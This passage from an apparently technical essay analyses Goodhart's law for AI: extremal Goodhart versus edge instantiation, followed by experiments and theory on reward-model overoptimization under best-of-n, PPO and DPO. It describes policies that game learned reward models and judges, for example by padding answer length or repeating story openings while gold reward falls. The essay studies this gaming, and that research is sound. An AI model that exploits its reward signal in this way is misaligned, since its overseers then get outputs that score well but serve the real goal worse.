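The circle also treats the goal and the proxy symmetrically. The best possible state for the goal has V = 5 and U = 0, so it also lies on the edge but has only an average proxy value. Yudkowsky points out that happiness and smiles aren't symmetric in this way. Maximizing true happiness would produce more smiles than usual, even if only a tiny fraction of the possible number, but a world that maximized smiles would contain no happiness. He takes this asymmetry as a hint about when a proxy will fail badly, and admits that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions.

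### Cases that fit one idea and not the other

The circle can't show whether the two ideas are the same, because both apply to it. Other cases can.

Garrabrant's sugar example is extremal Goodhart without edge instantiation. People evolved to like sugar because, when it was scarce, eating it correlated with good nutrition and survival. Now that it is plentiful, they eat too much and become less healthy. The amounts are extreme compared with the ancestral diet, but the harm begins with ordinary meals, far below the most sugar a person could obtain.

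Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest formula for a change in regime can separate extremal Goodhart from edge instantiation even more sharply. The goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant above it. Let the first constant be 0, the second −3 and the threshold 10. At a proxy of 10 the goal is 10, and at 11 it is 8. Someone who stops at 11 has been misled by the change in the relationship. But the goal then climbs again, passing 10 once the proxy is above 13 and reaching 17 at a proxy of 20. If 20 is the highest value possible, maximizing the proxy also maximizes the goal, even though the relationship changed along the way.

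Edge instantiation can also occur when the proxy never correlated with the goal. Suppose an engineer asks a design program for the lightest bracket that holds a 100 kg load. The program returns a lattice of thin struts that holds exactly 100 kg when the weight hangs straight down, but snaps when bumped. The engineer hadn't observed that lighter brackets tend to be better, and among ordinary brackets the lighter ones may well be worse. The bracket snaps because the criterion didn't require it to survive bumps, and minimizing weight removed the material that would have let it.

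Schmidhuber's compression goal is a real proposal of this sort. He arrived at it by considering what would score well, and no AI had yet pursued it with good results. On Arbital, Yudkowsky himself distinguishes an unforeseen maximum, which requires only that the programmer expects the objective to have a good maximum, from a context disaster, which follows a period of good behavior. Because of that earlier good behavior, a context disaster is much closer to extremal Goodhart than an unforeseen maximum is.

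A defender of the link could fairly answer that Schmidhuber had a correlation in mind, since he cited human science and art, which do find patterns that compress experience. That makes his proposal a mixed case, unlike the bracket, which has no history of such a correlation.

The cauldron example also separates the two ideas. Its score can only be 0 or 1, and four buckets and a flooded workshop both earn 1, so neither outcome has an extreme score. Even if we treat the expected score as the real proxy, the flood's 0.9999 is less than a tenth of a percent higher than the sensible plan's value, while the state of the workshop is completely different. If such a small increase counts as extreme, the word no longer distinguishes unfamiliar proxy values from familiar ones.

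Finally, an extreme can be harmless. Neth describes a case in which two valuable features, x and y, share a limited budget, x + y ≤ 5. The goal is x + 2y, but the proxy counts only y. If neither feature can go below zero, maximizing the proxy puts everything into y and leaves x at zero. This is as lopsided as the budget permits, but it is also the best available outcome, with a goal value of 10, because each unit of y is worth two units of x. If x were worth three times as much as y, the same search would produce the worst way to spend the full budget. Whether an extreme result is bad therefore depends on how the true goal values what the search gave up.

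### Identity, special case or overlap?

People do use "extremal Goodhart" and "edge instantiation" interchangeably. In the discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, one of the post's writers equates extremal Goodhart with the argument that an AI would "use the atoms for something else", a standard summary of how a maximizer could destroy things it wasn't told to value. A reviewer of the same post illustrates proxy failure by saying that smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more imitation faces than real ones. Garrabrant's early post lists edge instantiation among the concepts related to Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky's name for the tendency of hard optimization of a proxy to find the places where the proxy overstates the goal. But the list also includes overfitting and the winner's curse, so it is evidence only that Garrabrant considered these concepts related.

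Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation are not identical, because each can occur without the other. Of the cases above, sugar and the change in regime at 10 are only extremal Goodhart, while the bracket and the cauldron are only edge instantiation.

Edge instantiation is more plausibly a special case of extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches the objective's maximum. The argument would be that no designer picks an objective at random. People ask for smiles because in their experience smiles accompany happiness, and they ask for a full cauldron because in their experience full cauldrons have never come with floods. The choice is always based on some ordinary experience, so when the maximum is bad, a pattern that somebody relied on has failed to hold there.

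The bracket example doesn't fit this argument, because the engineer relied on no pattern between lightness and quality. This reading also has to stretch "observed correlation" to cover any assumption that things will go on as usual. Extremal Goodhart would then no longer require a relationship that someone measured in one region and that fails in another, which is the part of the definition that makes it testable. The cauldron example would stretch the definition further, because its proxy value is hardly extreme.

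Extremal Goodhart is also not a special case of edge instantiation. Edge instantiation occurs at a maximum, but extremal Goodhart can occur far from one, as when people eat too much sugar.

The remaining possibility, that the two concepts overlap, fits all the cases. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy's value is extreme compared with the values people have seen, while in edge instantiation, the solution is extreme compared with what the designer had in mind. Wadlow's height was extreme in the first sense. A flooded workshop with a score of 1 is extreme only in the second. The tiny smiling faces are extreme in both, because their number is far beyond anything in human experience and each one is as small as the definition allows.

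The definitions also cover different parts of a search. Extremal Goodhart can begin anywhere beyond the familiar range, so measurements taken partway through the search are relevant to it. In the circle example, the average goal value starts to fall at a level that one draw in 14,000 reaches. Edge instantiation concerns the end of the search, which a sampler would need tens of trillions of draws to get near. An experimenter who stopped at 60,000 draws would see the first hint of a decline but learn almost nothing about the final point from the data alone.

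The edge instantiation hypothesis is also a stronger claim. Extremal Goodhart is the claim that worlds with extreme proxy values *may* be very different from ordinary ones. One example shows that the mechanism exists, and a proxy that holds up at high values doesn't refute it. The edge instantiation hypothesis on Arbital covers most of the objectives that anyone might try to formalize or teach, so no single example could establish it, and a run of objectives with good maxima would count against it.

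Extremal Goodhart and edge instantiation coincide when three conditions hold: people trusted the proxy because it had worked in ordinary cases, the highest proxy values lie outside those cases, and the search is strong enough to reach a maximum that the designer would reject. Extremal Goodhart then explains why the proxy's past success gave no warning, and edge instantiation describes where the search ended up. A reward model could easily meet the first two conditions, since it learns from comparisons between ordinary responses but can score any text. The third depends on how far the search goes.

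## What did the overoptimization experiments measure and find?

In an early measurement of reward-model overoptimization, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained several summarization policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the base policy than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written themselves. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with lower labeler approval. One policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy, far more than any best-of-n search could reach.

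The experiments also used best-of-n to select summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. With this worse proxy, human approval peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with the learned reward models.

Each point on such a curve needs a new round of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold model, so they could collect enough points to fit a formula.

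### The 2022 experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, after the researchers excluded two smaller ones that did little better than guessing.

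In most runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers optimized it with either best-of-n or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They used no KL penalty in the main runs, and they scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

One of their examples is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy chose among the policy's answers.

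| Draws (n) | Answer the proxy chose | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared within ten draws but was later replaced by answers that the proxy scored higher. The gold score jumps up and down because this is a single prompt, but it follows a smooth curve when averaged over many prompts.

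### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In their reinforcement learning runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The curves fit two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

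Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b differ by method and reward model. In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to d, although the researchers did not find a formula that predicted it well.

To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, we set its slope, a − 2bd, to zero. This gives

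d = a/2b

and a gold reward of a²/4b at that point. (A chart caption in the paper calls a/2b the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reward returns to zero, the base policy's average, when a − bd = 0. That is at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak.

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gold reward is b·exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when log d = a/b, so at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the distance of the peak, or about 2.7 times.

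If we measure distance as a multiple x of the distance at which the gain peaks, the coefficients cancel. The gain as a fraction of its peak is then x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak's | KL divergence, as a multiple of the peak's | Gain left, best-of-n | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
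| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −195% | 0% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a developer who overshoots the peak by half still keeps most of the gain. For best-of-n, the decline after the peak also takes a very large number of draws. In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. The gain is still 0.66 at 60,000 draws, and it reaches zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws per prompt.

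Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### Why the formulas can't be run to infinity

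The researchers proposed the best-of-n law before collecting the results between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, and it predicted them accurately. Such advance predictions are rare for curve fits, but the extra draws increased d by only about 30%. The test of the reinforcement learning law was weaker because the researchers chose that formula after looking at all their curves. They then checked that a fit to the early part of each run predicted the later part.

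Both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows. Gao and colleagues, who attribute the downward bend mostly to extremal Goodhart, describe this limit as an unbounded loss of utility. The experiments can't establish that, and for a language model with a length limit it can't be literally true. Such a model can write only finitely many responses, and the gold model gives each a finite score, so the average gold reward can't fall below the lowest of those scores.

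The distance also has a limit. If the base policy produces the proxy's highest-scoring response once in 10^20 samples, the best-of-n curve for that prompt ends at 46 nats, or d = 6.8, and its height there is the gold model's score for that response. A parabola fitted to the first 10 nats gives no information about that score.

The choice of formula also matters more outside the measured range than inside it. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tried a more general form, d(a − b d^γ), which is the best-of-n law when γ = 1 and approximates the logarithmic law when γ is close to zero. The best fits had small values of γ, and they chose the logarithm because it has one fewer coefficient. If the best-of-n and logarithmic laws have the same peak, they differ by a tenth of the peak gain at half the peak distance, and by 2.7 times the peak gain at three times the peak distance.

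The reinforcement learning law certainly fails at the other end, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. This would mean that the first tiny change to the policy improves it at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues point this out and say the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models overoptimized less. With the policy and training data held constant, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so almost all of the difference came from b.

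Because b is inside an exponential, a modest decrease in b moves the peak much further out. If a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain there by about a third. The gain still declines after the peak. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, so the trend describes smaller models getting better at imitating a larger one.

More preference data also helped, although reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. New data helped more than repeating the same data. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different ones to 0.655. The researchers could not describe how a and b depend on the amount of data as neatly as they could for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias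 (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later found that the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Two policy sizes can't establish a trend, which the researchers list as a limitation.

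### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. The ideal solution to penalized reinforcement learning multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so anyone who knows the base policy π₀ and the solution π can work backward to the reward:

r = β log(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the usual preference loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The model then serves as its own implicit reward model. Two related methods change only the shape of the loss. IPO trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough.

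Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary data, using all three methods and seven values of β. They measured each model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the one in the dataset. This setup has no separate proxy score, so overoptimization here means that the win rate falls as the model moves further from its starting point.

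The win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, the models usually did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The decline is puzzling because these methods never search for responses that exploit flaws in a fixed scorer. Rafailov and colleagues explain it with a small example. Suppose one labeler prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with response C. The loss is lowest when the model treats A and B equally. A model that gives each a probability of one half achieves this loss, but so does a model that makes both equally unlikely and nearly always answers C, because the comparisons contain nothing about C. In a toy problem with a single recorded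 preference, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability onto sequences absent from the data.

The study also fitted the 2022 formulas to the win rates. The reinforcement learning law, which is logarithmic, had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the logarithmic law. The rise and fall appears with a different training method and judge, but the data don't show which formula is right, and the two formulas disagree strongly about what happens at KL divergences beyond the measured range.

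### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such models as judges to train story-writing models. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the better story was the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train two kinds of judge, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges give a verdict immediately, while reasoning judges write out their thinking first.

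The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy generated two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. Every ten steps, the researchers saved new stories from the policy. The gold model later compared these stories to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. As in chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

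The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher gold rating in seven of the eight matched comparisons. Even among reasoning judges, one version of a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had little or no relation to the win rate. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't measure how a judge will rate the stories that a policy learns to write for it.

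On average, policies' final ratings were 60 Elo below their peak with answer-only judges and 130 below with reasoning judges. At those gaps, the peak version would beat the final one in about 59% and 68% of the gold model's comparisons, respectively.

These averages probably overstate the decline. The peak is the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings, so even a policy that had stopped changing would seem to have declined from its peak. Four of the answer-only runs peaked at step 420 or later, and only about 460 steps were recorded, which leaves little time to see whether a decline followed. The evidence is clearer in one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

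Policy size also mattered here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' 2022 study. With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. With answer-only judges of the same size, larger policies did better. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peaked at the same KL divergence, while these peaks are measured in training steps. Raychev and colleagues don't trust their KL records enough to make the comparison, since earlier processing had smoothed some of them. They suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they have one run per setting and no direct evidence of the mechanism.

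A policy could also earn a high gold rating with repetitive stories. When the policy and its answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. Most readers would notice this after reading a few, but a judge that compares two stories written for the same prompt can't detect that stories for other prompts begin the same way.

### The gold reward is also a learned model

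All of these studies use a model to measure performance on the true goal. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses the same setup, defends this choice by comparing a small reward model that imitates a large one to a large reward model that imitates human judgment, which is more complicated still. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also used a gold model and found that overoptimization shrinks over repeated rounds of training.

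The analogy works well for the proxy's failure to learn how the gold model would score answers, but it leaves out the gold model's own errors. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge. People make such errors too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are especially hard to detect. If both overrate long answers, optimization makes the answers longer and both scores rise. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, in which case the measured decline would be smaller than the real one. The measured decline could also be larger than the real one, since a gold model may give unfairly low scores to good responses unlike any it saw in training.

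Raychev and colleagues had particular reason to worry, because their gold model, judges and policies all came from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model was itself an answer-only judge. No people scored the stories, but a larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the story from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

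In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained and evaluated instruction-following models on human preferences, and separately on preferences simulated by language models. Overoptimization appeared with human feedback, and also with a simulation that used 13 artificial annotators and randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (66%), but its overoptimization results were qualitatively different. A simulated judge can therefore agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still fail to reproduce the effects of optimizing against human feedback. Random label noise can't be necessary for overoptimization, though, since Gao and colleagues saw it without any.

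A more recent study used human ratings but examined only very gentle optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the other people's ratings as the true goal. Instead of training a model, they gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. They proved that for small divergences the gain is approximately

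A d + B d²

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the best-of-n law with a = A and b = −B.

The first coefficient depends on how strongly the proxy and the human ratings vary together, and the second on how the curve begins to bend. On the summaries, the average human rating rose by about 0.21 points at 0.10 nats. Forecasts were off by 0.017 on average with both terms and by 0.031 without B.

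Almost any smooth curve resembles a quadratic close to its starting point, so the match with the 2022 formula is less impressive than it looks. B can also be positive, and Choi and colleagues caution that even a negative B shows only that the gain is slowing, not that it will eventually fall. An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and fall. For example, a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

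Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. The 2020 curve scored by people extends to policies hundreds of nats from where they started, but it covers a single task and an early reward model. The evidence for the precise shape between these ranges, including both formulas and the positions of their peaks, comes from learned judges.

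## Why does true reward fall: is it extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues matched the two coefficients in their fitted formulas to Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward from the start, and they interpreted the gap between a and the proxy's initial slope as regressional Goodhart. They expected extremal Goodhart to be mostly responsible for b, which bends the curve down, but they ran no experiment that divided the effect between the two causes. They also wrote that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

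The coefficients can't determine the division, because in the reinforcement learning formula, R = d(a − b log d), the balance between a and b depends on the unit of KL divergence. Converting nats to bits multiplies d by 1.2, which adds 0.18 to the ratio a/b without changing the curve.

### What independent noise can and can't do

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues proved that the expected gold reward at a given proxy reward is then

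mean gold + (proxy − mean gold − mean noise) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Suppose both means are 0, the variance of the gold reward is 1 and the variance of the noise is 0.25. The slope is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, the same as in the circle example before the cut, so the gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy reward. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the gold reward, the slope is 0.1, which is still positive.

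The result doesn't require the gold reward to be normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that with independent normal noise, the slope at any proxy score is

Var(true value among responses with that score) / Var(noise)

A variance can't be negative, so the slope can't be either. In the example above, responses with the same proxy score have gold rewards with a variance of 0.2, so the slope is again 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Noise of this kind can slow the gain almost to nothing but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues likewise concluded from their formula that, since the gold reward fell, either the noise broke their assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

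Independent noise, whatever its distribution, also can't make best-of-n choose worse responses on average than a random draw from the base policy. For any given value of the noise, a better response gets a higher score and is more likely to win. Very bad noise can wipe out the whole gain, but average quality can fall below the base policy's only if the error is related to quality.

Gui and colleagues also rank the base policy's responses to each prompt by proxy score and plot the average true value at each rank, which gives a calibration curve. The best-of-n result is a weighted average of this curve, with more weight on the top ranks as n grows. They prove that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. If the best-of-n curve declines, the calibration curve must turn down somewhere, so any explanation has to account for some higher-ranked responses being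 worse than lower-ranked ones. We can't tell why they are worse from the decline alone.

### Responses unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward to optimization moving the policy away from the responses on which the reward model was trained. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn to score longer answers higher at any length, although beyond some length the extra words add nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence: A Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) introduces the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training responses and on those of the optimized policy.

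Answers do get longer in practice. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), policies trained with PPO wrote answers that approached the maximum length the model could generate, while a KL penalty kept answers shorter. Gao and colleagues had also seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

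This is weaker evidence for extremal Goodhart than it seems, because Gao and colleagues also used answer length to illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then adds words without adding information. Such padding is useless in short answers too. To support the extrapolation account, an experiment would have to show that the reward model scores length correctly within the range of its training data and incorrectly beyond it.

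Best-of-n is also difficult to explain as extrapolation in the strict sense, because its candidates come from the base policy, as did the responses in Gao and colleagues' training pairs. Their 90,000 pairs contained 180,000 responses, of which about 180 would rank in the top 1 in 1,000 for their prompt and about three in the top 1 in 60,000. The kind of response that a best-of-1,000 search selects was therefore rare in the training data but not absent. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that the base policy would practically never write, so strict extrapolation is a more natural explanation there.

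Gui and colleagues had a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, score the same answers in several formats, using 500 competition math problems with 256 answers each. When the input included both the question and the answer, the share of correct selections peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline. When it included only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The answers were identical, so the scoring must have caused the fall. But there was no clear decline when the researchers hid the question and kept the usual chat layout. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the fall, and the unusual layout may have contributed. That would fit the extrapolation account, although the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the layout.

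### Error with heavy tails

Independent error can also make true reward fall if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of its values that are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, 51% of the values above 4 are also above 5. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward isn't, an enormous proxy score nearly always comes from an enormous error.

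Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty may give no protection in this situation. If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base policy below the limit.

The proof constructs such a policy by slightly raising the total probability of responses with extreme proxy rewards and barely changing the rest of the distribution. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The base policy then scores above a million once in 10^18 responses, and these scores average 1.5 million. A policy that produces such responses once in 100,000 gains about 15 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Its true quality barely changes, because 99.999%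 of its responses come from the same distribution as before. If the proxy rewards followed a normal distribution with the same variance, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 150 nats.

Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for the outcome in which the proxy reward grows without limit but the true value ends up no better than the base policy's. But they also proved that if the error and the true goal are independent and light-tailed, and the true goal has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

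The theorem proves that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that every method finds them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the reward from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. For these distributions, best-of-n therefore can't reach enormous proxy rewards with almost no divergence.

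Gui and colleagues proved that, with independent heavy-tailed error and a bounded true goal, the average true value eventually returns to that of a random draw. How soon this happens depends on the tail. In their simulations with up to 512 draws, the heaviest-tailed errors produced clear declines, but a distribution only slightly heavier-tailed than the normal produced none, because its decline would have required more draws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for power-law errors, which implies that even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may become counterproductive once selection is stricter than the top 14%.

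Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavier tail.

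Random samples rarely contain extreme scores, so they also used an algorithm for finding adversarial inputs, which changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. The chat model would produce that sequence with probability about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and would raise the average score by only about 0.02, far less than ordinary selection could at that divergence.

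These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores, not the errors. They could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and OpenAI's reward models may differ from the open ones. Still, outliers too rare to appear in 16,000 responses could hardly explain a decline that begins within the first thousand draws. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably happened because the error depends on the true value, not because of heavy tails.

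### Error that depends on quality

Assuming independence makes proofs easier, but there is little reason to expect it of a learned reward model. A confident wrong answer may score highly because of the same features that make it bad. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can make true reward rise and then fall even when all the scores are normally distributed.

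They consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct. Proxy scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25 for incorrect ones. The proxy is then fairly accurate, ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one 73% of the time. These distributions give the following table.

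| Proxy score | Draws that reach it | Share of answers correct at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 9 | 73% |
| 3 | 1 in 65 | 75% |
| 4 | 1 in 980 | 70% |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 56% |
| 6 | 1 in 1.9 million | 32% |
| 7 | 1 in 170 million | 11% |

At modest scores, correct answers benefit from their higher mean. At very high scores, the larger spread of the incorrect answers matters more, because each extra point is only 0.8 standard deviations for them and a full standard deviation for correct answers. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at about

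n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In the example this is e^8, or about 3,000 draws. They describe the formula as a leading-order approximation, and here it gives a number roughly ten times too low, because the two curves have equal upper tails at a score of 5.

Gui and colleagues proved a more general version for bounded rewards. If the error is normal but its spread depends on the true value, then as n grows, best-of-n selects responses with the true value at which the error's spread is largest. If that value is below average, best-of-n does worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where best-of-n failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

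Greater accuracy in the wrong place can even do harm. Kwa and colleagues consider a true value with a standard deviation of 1 and an error that always averages zero. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, stronger selection raises the true value without limit. Now remove the error from every response more than one standard deviation from the average, leaving the ordinary responses as noisy as before. The true value no longer grows without limit, because an ordinary response with a lucky error is far more likely to reach an extreme score than an excellent response with none. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, since the best of the ordinary responses need slightly less luck.)

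A plain correlation between error and goal is not enough to explain a rise and fall. At a 2025 workshop on human feedback, Majka and El-Mhamdi presented results for a goal and an error that are jointly normal and have a covariance c. Under strong selection, the expected goal rises with the proxy threshold at a slope of

(Var(goal) + c) / (Var(goal) + Var(error) + 2c)

With the variances used earlier, 1 and 0.25, the slope is 0.8 when c = 0, about 0.71 when c = 0.25, and 1 when c = −0.25. It stays positive for every possible covariance as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and the covariance is negative enough, the slope can be negative, but then the true value falls from the start. Jointly normal variables have a straight-line relationship, so they can't produce a peak.

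Their other example makes the error heavy-tailed and tends to give the largest errors to the worst options. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum, whereas independent heavy-tailed error would only return it to its average. The fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the proxy threshold divides the expected goal by about 4 for a power-law exponent of 3, and by about 16 for an exponent of 5. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how the error and the goal are related, as well as how heavy the tail is. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi), from the same workshop, traces such relationships to causal structure, such as a hidden factor that influences both the goal and the proxy.

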